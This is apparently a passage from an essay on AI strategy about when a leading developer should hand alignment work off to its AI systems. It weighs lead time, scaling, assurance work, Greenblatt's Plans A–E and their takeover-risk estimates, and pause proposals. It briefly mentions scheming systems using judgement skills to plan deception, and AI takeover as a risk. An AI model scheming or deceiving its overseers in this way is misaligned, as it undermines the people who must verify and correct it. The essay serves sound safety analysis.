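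Oversight may allow more progress than the argument assumes. In Lukas Finnveden's (2023) early model of how to use a lead, a cautious group of developers stops advancing capabilities once going further would be too dangerous, then puts all its AI systems to work on alignment. Finnveden estimates that each month of lead would provide the equivalent of 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. A six-month lead would therefore provide the equivalent of seven and a half years of their work, without any handoff.

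Finnveden more or less made up the main input, the amount of AI-written text that equals a second of a researcher's work. He also warned that progress could be dramatically slower if the methods depended on human supervisors, who are few and slow. His model is therefore best read as an estimate of how much work is available if it is easy to check.

### When delay forces more scaling

If a company postpones its handoff for too long, it may not have enough time left for its present systems to do the necessary work, so it has to build faster ones. Building them uses up more of the lead, so the systems then have to be faster still.

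Suppose a company has a six-month lead, dealing with outside dangers would take its staff 50 years, and its AI systems work 200 times as fast as its staff. The systems need three months to do that work, so the company has to hand off by the end of month 3. If it waits until the end of month 4, the systems can do only 33 years of work in the time left, and they would have to be 300 times as fast as the staff to finish.

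Another month of scaling might make the systems 300 times as fast, but only one month would then remain. They could do 25 years of work in that month and would have to be 600 times as fast to finish. If speed grows by half each month, further scaling increases the total work they can do only while more than about two and a half months remain. The stronger system would also need new assurance work, because the earlier tests examined a weaker one.

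The best option is to hand off on time. If that is no longer possible, the company may do better to hand off to its current system and let it try to gain time than to train another.

A company can also prepare by improving the skills that a handoff requires, such as judgement, strategy and research on questions without clear answers. Because these skills are hard to measure, customers reward them less than programming, so companies will probably neglect them. If AI systems acquired them sooner, a company could hand off at a lower level of general capability and have more of its lead left. But the same skills could help a scheming system plan, so the training has to improve useful work more than it improves deception.

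The argument for an early handoff also treats a disaster in month 1 as no worse than one in month 6. But the extra five months might bring an international agreement, drastic government action or a serious setback for the rival. If the chance of such an event were 5 percent a month, waiting five months would give the company a 23 percent chance of never having to take the risk of a handoff. A company should therefore hesitate to rush a handoff if the politics around it are changing fast.

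### How the plan changes with the lead

In October 2025, Greenblatt arranged the possibilities as a series of plans. Each requires less political will than the one before and allows less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperating internationally | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and slow, controlled progress |
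| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | A rapid and probably messy handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company | No dedicated lead, and limited computing power | Some safety research and preparation for a plausibly safe handoff |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. The lead accounts for only part of this difference, since a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways.

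The best time to slow down depends on the plan. With only a few months, Redwood Research would spend most of them at the highest capability level the company can make reasonably safe. With about ten years, it would slow progress throughout, stop for a while before the handoff and save some time for the AI systems. With decades, people could pause immediately and look for alternatives to a handoff, such as improving human intelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen consider one such alternative, running detailed copies of human brains on computers, almost hopeless under Plan C.

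The six-month schedule is for Plan C, but Plan D may be more likely. According to Timewell (2026), the AI 2040 team gives Plan D a 25 to 50 percent chance, the highest of any plan, and Plan A 3 to 15 percent. Under Plan D, the safety team can't stop the company from scaling. Because the team has too few resources, it may have to wait for stronger systems before it can complete even basic preparations for a handoff.

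Even Plan C leaves a lot of risk. On the handoff curve used above, reducing the risk to 1 percent takes 39 months of assurance work. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

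Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The company has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. He estimated that doing this throughout the transition to very powerful AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

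Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The interval between the two would therefore grow by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, and the roadmap places the pause and the handoff in about that interval. If the rule covered every American company, the leader would keep its full advantage over American rivals, but Chinese developers outside the rule would gain on all the American companies.

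### Letting a rival overtake

A company can also keep working on safety after it has used up its whole lead. Greenblatt and Larsen call this self-immolation. The company stops scaling, puts all its resources into safety research and preparing for a handoff, and offers the results to whichever developer eventually hands off to AI. Its sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that it takes the danger seriously.

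Under the stopping rule, letting a rival go first makes sense if the company can bring Q, the loss if overtaken, below its own handoff risk. Suppose its lead is almost gone and a handoff now would carry a risk of 0.45. If Q is 0.6, the company should hand off. If its research would make the rival safer and lower Q to 0.4, it should let the rival go first.

Much depends on whether the rival would use the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think it might well not, but warn that a company has a selfish reason to believe this. They consider the option politically unlikely because chief executives will want to stay ahead. Yet they think people may later see it as the obviously right choice. A company could make the option more realistic by agreeing in advance with a rival on which methods it would share and how the rival would use them.

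### Handing off too late and with too little preparation

Race models predict that competition leaves developers too little time for assurance work. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly but hand off too late. These predictions are compatible if capability keeps growing during the delay, even though in most race models a later handoff is better prepared.

Suppose a company reaches the minimum handoff capability at the start of January. If it follows the six-month schedule, it stops scaling and hands off in May, after 4.3 months of assurance work. If it keeps training stronger models instead, people may go on approving the systems' work until September, when the systems are too fast for that approval to mean much. By then the company may have tested its latest model for only one month. It has handed off four months later than it should have, with about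 three months less assurance work on the system that takes over.

The systems are also stronger than the ones it could have used in May. If their handoff risk starts at 70 percent instead of 50, one month of work lowers it only to 63 percent. Under the original schedule, the risk would have fallen to 33 percent.

Competition helps explain why companies might do this. Stronger models bring in customers and keep a company ahead whether or not it ever announces a handoff, so racing pushes capability forward without giving anyone a reason to plan when people will stop checking the AI's work. In race models, by contrast, a developer must reach the finish line to win the prize, so it has a strong reason to get there early.

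A planned handoff is also awkward for a company. Redwood Research points out that companies may deny making one because it sounds frightening, which lets them also deny that their systems need to be aligned well enough for it. A company also has a reason not to build systems with good judgement, because they might say it has been reckless. Even after a handoff, a company might ignore its systems' advice to slow down.

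Anyone applying a race model to a company that keeps scaling should therefore use it to predict how much assurance work the final system receives, not the date of the handoff. Even this prediction may be too high. Under the leader's margin rule, s = Δ/e, a developer with a three-month lead and an enmity of 1 has time for three months of assurance work. If it leaves 1.5 months of that lead to its AI systems, as in the table above, it has time for only half as much.
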